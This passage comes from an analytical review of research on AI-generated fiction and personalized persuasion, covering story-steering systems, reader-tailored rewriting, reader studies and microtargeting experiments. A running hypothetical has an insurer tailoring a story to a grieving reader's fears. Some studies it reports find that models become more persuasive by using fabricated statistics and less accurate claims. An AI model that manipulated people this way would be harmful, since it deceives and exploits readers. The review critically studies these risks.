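The researchers also tested larger differences, using pairs of generated passages whose scores from the model were more than 20 points apart. People read an opening, the human author's next passage and two generated alternatives, then chose the alternative whose suspense or humour was closer to the human author's. The majority of five people agreed with the model in 94 of 114 cases for suspense (82.5 percent) and 91 of 126 for humour (72.2 percent). Random guessing would match the model half the time. When cases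 where people split three to two were excluded, agreement rose to 91.5 percent for suspense and 78.3 percent for humour.

So the model judges large differences fairly well, especially in suspense. These percentages don't show that readers preferred the steered stories or that anyone would notice a one-point improvement.

The only direct comparison using readers' own ratings covered eight openings for each kind of text. On a nine-point scale, steering reduced the error for humour from 1.44 to 0.95 but increased it for suspense from 0.92 to 1.10. Neither difference was statistically significant. Li and colleagues say they couldn't afford a full human comparison because readers disagree so much that each story needs many ratings. It is therefore still unclear whether steering works on readers, particularly for suspense.

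The system also handles only one reaction at a time, but the insurer wants Ines to feel both dread about debt and tenderness towards her son, without becoming irritated at whoever sent the story. Li and colleagues don't know whether a writer model could follow several targets at once, or what would happen if those targets conflicted.

Most importantly, the target describes a typical reader's reaction. Even if GPT-5.4 mini predicted the average reaction perfectly, it would rate the quarrel over debt at 50 out of 100, while Ines would rate it at about 80. If the target were 50, the system would keep the quarrel and upset her far more than intended.

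Adapting the system to her would require replacing the measuring model with one that predicts her ratings, but the selection formula could stay the same. The joke study suggests that her ratings of many similar scenes would be the best data for this. A device that sensed her reactions as she read might supply those ratings without asking her for them.

### Rewriting novels for particular tastes

*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to writing for individuals. The system uses a description of a reader's preferences to rewrite a chapter of an existing novel for that reader, without changing the main plot.

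The preferences come from Goodreads, a website where people review books. The researchers collected reviews by 780 readers and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn them into profiles with headings for plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. They also generated extra profiles from these. For each novel, they chose five profiles and had Gemini rewrite every chapter once for each profile. They then ranked the rewrites by how well they fitted each profile.

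One profile describes a reader who enjoys trade, negotiation and the workings of wealth. In the version of *Robinson Crusoe* for this reader, the wrecked ship becomes "a repository of capital", and Crusoe fears that losing his raft would be "a catastrophic loss of equity". The rewrite connects this language to Crusoe's earlier life as a plantation owner, which the system takes from a summary of the preceding chapters.

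The researchers used the ranked rewrites to train a scoring model. It reads a profile and a rewrite and produces a satisfaction score, s. For each pair of rewrites, training tries to reduce

loss = log(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)),

where s_w is the score of the higher-ranked rewrite and s_l that of the lower-ranked one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If the model has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes it to correct the order.

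Finally, they trained a fairly small writer model, Qwen3.5-9B, first to imitate Gemini's rewrites and then to get high scores from the scoring model. They penalized rewrites that were much longer or shorter than the original chapter.

In a pilot study with 10 people and 8 books, readers gave the original texts an average satisfaction rating of 3.43. Rewrites that followed a preference profile scored 3.51 without a summary of the earlier story and 4.27 with one.

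Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that good personalization requires more than a change of style. It could also mean that personalization contributed very little. The profile alone added 0.08 points, and the other 0.76 appeared only when the model also had the story's background. That background may have helped it write a richer chapter that anyone would enjoy more. The researchers would need a fourth version, with the background but no profile, to separate these explanations.

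The main tests used 867 chapters from 29 other novels and five new profiles, which the researchers generated rather than took from real reviewers. Their own scoring model scored the trained writer's version higher in 84 percent of comparisons with other small models and personalization methods, which isn't surprising, since the writer had trained on that model's scores. The trained writer had a much smaller advantage on PerSE, a separate automatic measure of how well a text suits a reader, scoring 7.78 compared with 7.69 for the best of the larger models that had received only instructions.

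Human checks of these results were limited. Three annotators compared 40 pairs of rewrites, and the scoring model's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.89. In an earlier check of the training data, ten annotators agreed with 81 percent of the rankings they examined. These checks support the claim that the scoring model can tell which text fits a written profile. But the annotators judged how well a text matched a description, rather than judging chapters written for them.

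A better test would have each of the 780 reviewers read two rewrites, one based on their own reviews and one based on a stranger's, without knowing which was which.

Even a successful result would concern tastes, which are only loosely related to what frightens or upsets someone. Ines's reviews might show that she likes family sagas and dislikes long descriptions. This would help an insurer write a story she would finish, but she might never mention her father's debts in her reviews, and they are the one subject that would make her dread the ending.

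## Whether generated writing moves readers more than writers' work does

A story can suit a reader's tastes and still fail to move them if it is poorly written. In blind comparisons, general readers now often prefer passages by language models to passages by trained writers. Experts tend to prefer the writers' passages, unless researchers have fine-tuned the model on one author's books. But most of these studies compared judgments of writing quality, and only a few measured how much the passages moved readers.

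### Trained writers against models

The most thorough comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage, then wrote up to 450 words. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

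The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They trained each copy to turn these descriptions back into the author's words.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written which. The writers never judged their own passages. Both groups chose the better-written passage for quality and the one closer to the real author's voice for style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model.

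| Model and question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. For experts' judgments of fine-tuned style the ratio is 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the model's passage divided by the odds of choosing the writer's. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, the ratio is

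(p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))².

A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to p = 0.74, or about three choices in four. The table's figures for prompted models come from the same conversion.

Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram flagged most strongly, partly because of their clichés, while general readers were much less bothered. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, before any editing. A writer would have earned $25,000 for the same number of words at the study's rates.

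The comparison wasn't quite even. Each fine-tuned model had trained on everything an author had published, while the writers had 20 passages and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The writers were also imitating someone else, which is a different skill from writing a good story of their own. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the fine-tuned results are based on 30 machine-written passages.

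In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave in the same experiment. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organization and clarity, often because a passage was easier to follow. Some mentioned a passage's emotional impact without saying what produced it. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery and syntax served the meaning.

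Ordinary readers also tended to prefer the models' writing in larger but less controlled tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54 percent preferred the AI text. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a poll with four stories by AI and four by established writers, each about 350 words long. Its 964 voters preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

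### Poems, whole stories and endings

Porter and Machery had already found a similar result for poetry in 2024, when non-expert readers did worse than chance at telling AI poems from those of famous poets. Asano and Bastos (2026) explain in *How Creative is AI writing?* that readers also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty, which helped convince them that a person had written the poems. Elkins adds that much of the most prized poetry may be harder for most people to enjoy.

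Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories in *Bot or not*, a 2026 journal article. Each participant in their first experiment read one story, either human-written or AI-generated. The Indian Express reports in *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* that the three human stories came from literary journals and the three AI stories from ChatGPT 4.0. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they gave any story a lower score if they believed a machine had written it.

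According to the Ukrainian news report *Не такі вже й помиї* (24tv.ua), the researchers used a questionnaire about mental and emotional involvement, which comes closer to measuring whether a story moves people. They suggested that ChatGPT's stories did well because they were more direct and had clearer themes.

With only six stories, though, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Suppose stories by the same kind of writer differ in how absorbing they are, with a standard deviation of τ. The difference between two averages of three stories then has a standard error of

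√(τ²/3 + τ²/3) ≈ 0.8τ,

however many people read them. Matching the stories by subject, as Sears and Weisberg did, reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Asano and Bastos used more stories and fewer readers in their study, which is in the repository of City St George's, University of London. They gave 58 people, many with a background in Japanese literature or creative writing, the openings of 25 Japanese stories. Readers ranked four endings to each: the author's own, one GPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one it wrote from detailed instructions, and one the author and GPT-4 wrote together. GPT-4 wrote about half the text of the joint endings.

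The researchers gave an ending 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for fourth. The joint endings averaged 5.8 points per story, the authors' own 5.6, the endings from detailed instructions 5.4 and those from the opening alone 5.2. The joint endings scored significantly higher than the ones GPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, but not significantly higher than the authors' own.

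Asano and Bastos also conclude that the joint endings came first for quality and last for originality. But readers never ranked originality. The claim about originality comes from two discussion groups, with seven people in all, who found the joint endings polished but undistinctive. A firmer result is that scores varied most from reader to reader for the authors' own endings, which some people loved and others disliked, and least for the joint endings. Some of the dislike may have come from how the researchers cut passages from longer works, which made some endings seem to skip events.

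Ordinary readers still prefer human work in some comparisons. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine* (2026), most participants preferred human translations of literary books, though the quality of the AI versions pleasantly surprised them.

### Why the studies disagree

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno looked for an explanation in the readers. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), they combined five datasets with 1,471 human and AI stories and 101 readers, from business students to critics. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and how much the emotion changes. They then treated a reader's opinion as a weighted sum:

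opinion of a text = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …,

where the weights belong to the reader.

Suppose story A scores 8 for readability and 4 for the development of its theme, and story B scores 4 and 7. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and theme a weight of 0.3 rates A at 6.8 and B at 4.9. A reader with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 rates A at 4.8 and B at 6.4. The two readers prefer different stories even though they agree on the scores for readability and theme.

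The researchers trained a separate program to predict each reader's choices, then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices. One group, mostly non-experts, responded to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, responded to themes, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling. So two audiences can disagree about whether an AI story is better than a writer's without either being wrong.

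In this comparison, critics judged one set of texts, business students another and online workers a third. Some of the difference between experts and non-experts may therefore come from the texts or from the questions researchers asked about them. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because experts and general readers judged the same pairs, and they still disagreed about the prompted models.

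GPT-4 and older models wrote the AI texts in the five datasets, so the texts are weak evidence of how good AI fiction is now. The differences between readers should persist after those models are replaced.

### How generated fiction is flat

People who call AI fiction flat may mean that its stories resemble one another, that too little happens in them, or that the feeling hardly varies. Rettberg and Wigers found all three problems in 2025 in 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini. Elkins reports that the typical protagonist in these stories lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. The plot was much the same whichever country the story was about.

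GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and the prompts were very general. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 10,272 published short stories, had another model write a prompt from each, and gave every prompt to all five. The original and generated stories totaled 61,608 and averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it had subplots.

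| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion appears mainly through explicit labels | 29% | 8% |

The last two rows show that these models constantly describe feeling through tight chests and cold sweat, where a human author might write that a character felt afraid. A reader may find one such story vivid but will probably notice the habit after reading twenty.

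A program told human stories from AI ones using only their plots and structure, scoring 93.2 out of 100. When the researchers had a model remove clichés and overwritten prose from 278 of the AI stories, leaving the plots unchanged, the program's score on those stories fell from 95.5 to 93.9.

Much of the flatness seems to come from post-training, which turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 32B before and after each step. They cut off human stories partway through and had every version write the rest.

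For 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, a classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence in the original endings and the generated ones.

| Ending | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Model before post-training | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The untrained assistant was melodramatic, and post-training overcorrected. The plots also moved more evenly after post-training. The researchers measured how far the subject shifts from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these shifts by their mean. Shifts of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.87 because one is much larger than the rest, while four shifts of 2 give 0. Post-training left this ratio 22 percent below the human level. Variation in style between stories fell to about half the human level.

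How flat the model's endings seem depends on which human stories they are compared with. Conflict, surprise and curiosity made up about 41 percent of the human New Yorker endings and 20 percent of the model's. On StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish, they made up about 23 percent of the human endings, and the gap with the model was about 6 points. This may be one reason general readers mind the flatness less than experts do, although Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't test their measures on readers.

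Elkins calls flatness an inadvertent safeguard against manipulation, but it protects readers from some emotional appeals more than others. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable during most of post-training, while conflict and surprise fell. A story about a dead father's kitchen depends mainly on sadness and warmth. The insurer would probably find it harder to generate a convincing quarrel over the debt than a tearful last page.

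### Elkins's three obstacles

Elkins thinks the way models are built explains their trouble with plots that are both surprising and inevitable, details that matter only later, and emotion that builds at several scales at once.

Her case about plot is that a model writes forwards, one token at a time, and has no way to work backwards from an effect. But surprise and inevitability are compatible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the drawer story ends with the discovery that the father borrowed the money to pay for his daughter's education. Earlier, the woman found her school photograph in his wallet and remembered that he never said how he paid the fees. One story of this kind in 1,000 has this ending, but among stories with these clues it is one in 20. The ending still surprises the reader, carrying log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. By Bayes' rule, the clues are also much more common in stories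 that end this way:

P(clues | ending) / P(clues) = P(ending | clues) / P(ending) = (1/20) / (1/1000) = 50.

The reader didn't see the ending coming, but in hindsight the clues fit it 50 times better than they fit the average story. A model can aim for this by first writing the ending into an outline, which then affects every token that follows. Elkins suggests producing several plots and judging them once they are complete. She says the only approach that has worked for her group so far keeps a person involved in that process.

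Her argument about details concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weights each earlier token when it predicts the next one. She writes that a model can't go back and change these weights once a later event reveals that a detail was important, which is only partly right. In a standard model, the stored representation of an earlier word stays fixed, but the model calculates new weights for every token it adds, so a barometer on page 1 can have almost no weight on page 2 and a great deal on page 200. Revision helps with the fixed representation, since a model can reread its draft with the ending already in the prompt and plant a better clue.

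As evidence, Elkins cites NoCha, a 2024 test of whether models can judge claims about novels. The models were right 59.8 percent of the time when a claim depended on a single sentence or so, and 41.6 percent when it depended on the whole book. These models are now more than two years old, and the test measured reading, not writing.

StoryScope offers newer and more direct evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how far a revelation makes readers reinterpret earlier scenes, human stories averaged 3.28 and AI stories 2.95. The five models wrote each story from a single prompt, and they trailed published authors by only a third of a point on the quality Elkins describes. These scores make it hard to argue that the architecture rules out such twists, though they don't measure how good the twists were.

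Coordinating emotion over a long text is probably the most serious of the three problems, though planning helps somewhat. Elkins cites work by Tian and colleagues in which performance improved by more than 40 percent when they gave models explicit information about story arcs, turning points and emotion. The steering system of Li and colleagues plans how suspense rises and falls from passage to passage. The OLMo results also count against a purely architectural explanation. Post-training didn't change the model's architecture, but before post-training the model wrote more than twice as much conflict as people do. Elkins accepts that safety training and commercial caution cause some of the blandness.

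A story can have more conflict without having it in the right places, and there is no evidence yet that planning or fine-tuning can sustain a reader's feelings through a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to choose words and build sentences as particular authors do, but only in passages of 450 words or less, which leave hardly any room for a clue to matter later or for feeling to build from scene to scene. The models therefore most clearly outperformed trained writers at a length where Elkins's obstacles barely arise. The insurer's story is only 800 words long, so the difficulty of sustaining feeling through a novel offers little reassurance in that case.

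### Liking, being moved and being changed

Someone can admire a passage without feeling much, or cry at a story they think is badly written. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about quality and style, so they measured how much people liked the writing. Sears and Weisberg's questions about absorption come closer to measuring whether readers were moved. Neither study shows that a story changed what readers believed or did afterwards.

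The answer can depend on whether a study measures readers' overall preference or their emotional response. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared pairs of short stories by different models, with none by human writers. They chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's about 61 percent of the time overall, and about 71 percent of the time when asked which story provoked more emotion. The gap between the two measures was wider for DeepSeek-R1, whose stories they preferred to its predecessor's only 43 percent of the time but chose as the more emotional 61 percent of the time.

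The seven readers agreed with one another on 53.8 percent of choices, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. An AI judge, by contrast, chose the newer type of model in 59 of 60 pairs across both comparisons. It also gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences. The researchers had picked this judge because its choices matched people's reasonably well on an earlier set of stories. A company that used such a judge to make its stories more moving might shorten the sentences without making the stories any more moving.

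Low agreement among readers also limits what a model's win in a blind comparison can show about any one reader. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage for quality 70 percent of the time, but their agreement about particular pairs was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Everyone who judged a pair saw the same two passages, and the model had no information about the readers, so it can't have won by tailoring its passages to them.

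A text can even get a higher average rating because its effect doesn't depend on how readers differ. Suppose half of the insurer's customers would rate a human-written story 9 out of 10 for dread and the other half would rate it 2, while everyone would rate the model's story 6. The model's story wins on average, 6 to 5.5. If the insurer knew which customers were which, it could send the human story to the first half and the model's to the second, raising the average to 7.5. The extra 1.5 points come from knowing the readers, and a higher average rating for the model's prose wouldn't show whether the model could provide that gain.

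Some readers already give a model this kind of information without being asked. Gupta and Antoniak (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some of them repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. Their choices about what to keep, reject and change are far better evidence of their particular tastes than a vote between two strangers' passages.

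## What personal information adds to a persuasive message

Instead of a story, the insurer could send Ines a 200-word letter about the debts that parents leave behind. If she then buys a policy, the sale doesn't show that knowing about her father helped, because a good letter about debt might have persuaded her even if the insurer had known nothing about her. Researchers therefore have to measure how persuasive generated text is on its own, and how much more persuasive it becomes when the model knows something about the recipient.

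### Three versions of one message

The clearest experiments compare three versions of a message. A model writes the generic version without any information about the recipient, the correctly tailored version from the recipient's own profile, and the wrongly tailored version from a profile that doesn't fit the recipient. The researchers assign people to versions at random and measure how far each version shifts their opinions or how much money it raises. If the average effects are G, C and W, then

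gain from tailoring = C − G

effect of the match = C − W

cost of a wrong profile = G − W.

The insurer cares most about C − G, since it would send the generic letter if it had no data. But that gain might have nothing to do with Ines, because a model told to tailor a letter may write more concretely or pick more unusual arguments, which could affect any reader. The wrongly tailored letter has the same kinds of changes without the facts about her. If it works as well as the letter based on her own profile, those facts added nothing.

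An experiment that compares only the two tailored versions can also mislead, because it doesn't test whether tailoring works better than a generic letter. If the correctly tailored letter scores 5 and the wrongly tailored one scores 2, the match matters, but the generic letter might also have scored 5. In that case, wrong tailoring made the letter less persuasive, and the insurer gained nothing over the generic letter by studying a year of Ines's messages to tailor it correctly.

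### GPT-4 in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking figure in favour of tailoring. The researchers had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and assigned each person a side. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

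People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81.2 percent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent's side than people who debated a human without that information. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information.

As with the odds ratios in Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of writers and models, the effect looks smaller as a probability. Suppose people who debate a human without data have a 50 percent chance of ending above some level of agreement with the opponent. Their odds are 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and raising the odds by 81.2 percent gives 1.812. The new probability is

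1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4 percent.

This matches the paper's other headline figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. If the chance had started at 20 percent, the same rise in odds would bring it to 31 percent. The table assumes a starting chance of 50 percent for all results.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Probability |
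|---|---|---|---|
| Human without data | – | – | 50% |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

The gain from tailoring, from 55 to 64 percent, is uncertain. The original paper reported it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 corrected a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were 48.7 percent higher with personal data than without, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent and the p-value is 0.07. The correction says this comparison can't establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. The experiment also didn't test deliberately mismatched messages, so even a clear gain might not have come from matching the message to the reader.

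Some later researchers attribute the whole 81.2 percent to personalization. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe it as a rise in the probability of persuasion with personalization, and used it to calculate their sample size. Their formula converts it to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, whereas the corrected comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data would have given 0.22.

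In their own experiment, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. This shows that a model can have a reader's profile and still fail to persuade. It doesn't measure the gain from tailoring, because the experiment had no untailored GPT-4 text.

### Political messages written for one voter

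*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared all three versions with a control group that read nothing. The 8,587 American participants first provided up to ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each in favour of a position on one of four issues. For the tailored versions, it had instructions to use the facts without mentioning them, so that readers wouldn't notice the targeting. The table shows how much each version raised support, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

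| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The wrongly tailored messages help show whether accurate facts about a reader make a message more persuasive. On digital privacy, they did as well as the correctly tailored messages, so accurate facts don't explain the 1.65-point advantage over the generic message, which wasn't statistically significant anyway. On NATO, the correctly tailored messages beat the wrongly tailored ones by almost five points, but the generic message beat both.

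Averaged over the issues, correctly tailored messages didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness from generic ones. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader instead of one didn't make its messages significantly more persuasive either. Readers did notice the tailoring a little. Those who received a correctly tailored message were about four percentage points more likely than the others to say their message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, so GPT-4 had evidently adapted its messages to them.

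Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their two experiments had nearly 3,700 American participants, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticised the 2024 study. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had never concluded that personalization doesn't work. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expected other experiments to find an advantage from personalization.

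### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues had already found more encouraging results with personality in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In their study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3. One ad might be aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other at someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked on an 11-point scale which ad was more effective, then filled in a Big Five questionnaire.

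A person who was one standard deviation more extraverted than another leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the ad written for extraverts. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. It was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

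These tests compare an ad for the reader's personality type with an ad for the opposite type, so they don't show whether a matched ad works better than an ordinary one. A quiet person may prefer the quiet ad because the loud one is irritating, and might have liked an ordinary iPhone ad just as much. The researchers also left out neuroticism, the trait most useful to an insurer that wants to frighten people, because they expected ads for calm people to appeal to anxious people too.

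Other researchers have found similar effects in politics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their level of openness. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings about such ads didn't remove this advantage. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion?*, an article about Teeny and Matz's review of the field, says the common theme of existing research is that personalized messages work better than generic ones, though the studies differ in important ways.

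Language models may be best at advertising when they don't need a profile of the reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people compared ads that models and human experts had tailored to particular personalities. Participants chose the model's ad 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study with 800 people, the ads used general devices, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and participants chose the model's ad 59.1 percent of the time. The second study also used images, so the difference between the two results doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

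### Donations to cancer charities

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured how much of their own money readers donated, rather than how they rated ads, in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one correctly tailored post and one wrongly tailored post. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it to the charities, and the researchers passed the donations on.

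The profiles contained only age group, gender, political leaning (left or right), and whether the person was religious. The wrong profile reversed all four, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would read an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science. In the second, which gave people a better chance, the researchers recruited 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write the tailored posts for their own demographic group, and offered $10 each to the writers of the ten most successful posts.

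GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than human posts in both experiments. In the first, the average GPT-4.5 post received 14.2 percent of a participant's bonus and the average human post received 12.7 percent, a difference of 0.15 cents. In the second, the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 percent, a difference of 0.28 cents.

Tailoring helped in only one of the experiments. In the first, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 percent and wrongly tailored posts 11.0 percent. These figures are averages across posts written by the model and posts written by people.

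Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the writers knew their audience. That could explain an improvement only in the human-written posts, since the researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment. They found no significant difference between the model and the human writers in how much tailoring raised donations, so it isn't clear whose tailored posts produced the gain. Some of the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

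Persuasiveness ratings give little evidence that tailoring improved the model's posts. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Ratings for the three versions of human-written posts didn't differ significantly. Perhaps the model followed wrong profiles more closely than people did, which made the mismatch more obvious.

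None of the human writers were professional fundraisers. Participants saw all six posts at once and divided a tiny, fixed sum of the researchers' money among them. The results therefore show which appeals attract a larger share of that sum, but not whether tailored appeals make people give more in total, which a charity would also want to know.

### Cheaper ways to be more persuasive

Even when personal data helps, a sender may gain more by changing something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several such changes in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants chatted with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues.

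The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts. They also gave all of it to a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the participant's mind most.

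Hackenburg and colleagues report that messages without personalization shifted opinion by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and that these methods together added 0.43 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. But it is only about 5 percent of the effect without personalization, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect before the change |
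|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| A conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |

Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personal information added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. The claims weren't always true, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

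This comparison may understate what a profile could do for a letter. Participants exchanged about seven messages with the model on average and could explain their views, so a model without a profile could learn some of the same things from the conversation. But Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages, where a profile should matter more, and found no significant gain.

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), shows how persuasive a model can be when it uses information about the issue. The models were instructed to provide information while arguing for positions on British policy. They were more persuasive than their human rivals, who included people selected for their persuasiveness and offered prizes of up to £1,000, with bonuses averaging about £8 per conversation.

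Personal facts and factual claims may also work better together. *Tailored Truths* (2025) compared several ways for a model to debate people. Personalization alone did worse than arguments that people simply read, while a system that combined personalization with statistics, including fabricated ones, did best. The combination might be more dangerous than either method alone, but its success doesn't show how much the personal facts contributed.

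Pooling the published experiments doesn't yet show how much personal information adds, because too few of them tested tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models and people were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

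Only one of the 12 results in the meta-analysis involved personal data. In that study, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4, given a profile, with humans, using 300 participants. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared models with people. This rule excluded the best test of tailoring, an experiment that compares generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages from the same model.

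### Why the gains are small and uneven

Most of the profiles in these experiments describe groups. An insurer can infer little from Ines's age, sex and politics about which argument would move her, and models predict individuals poorly even from much longer records. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have represented some groups inaccurately, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off.

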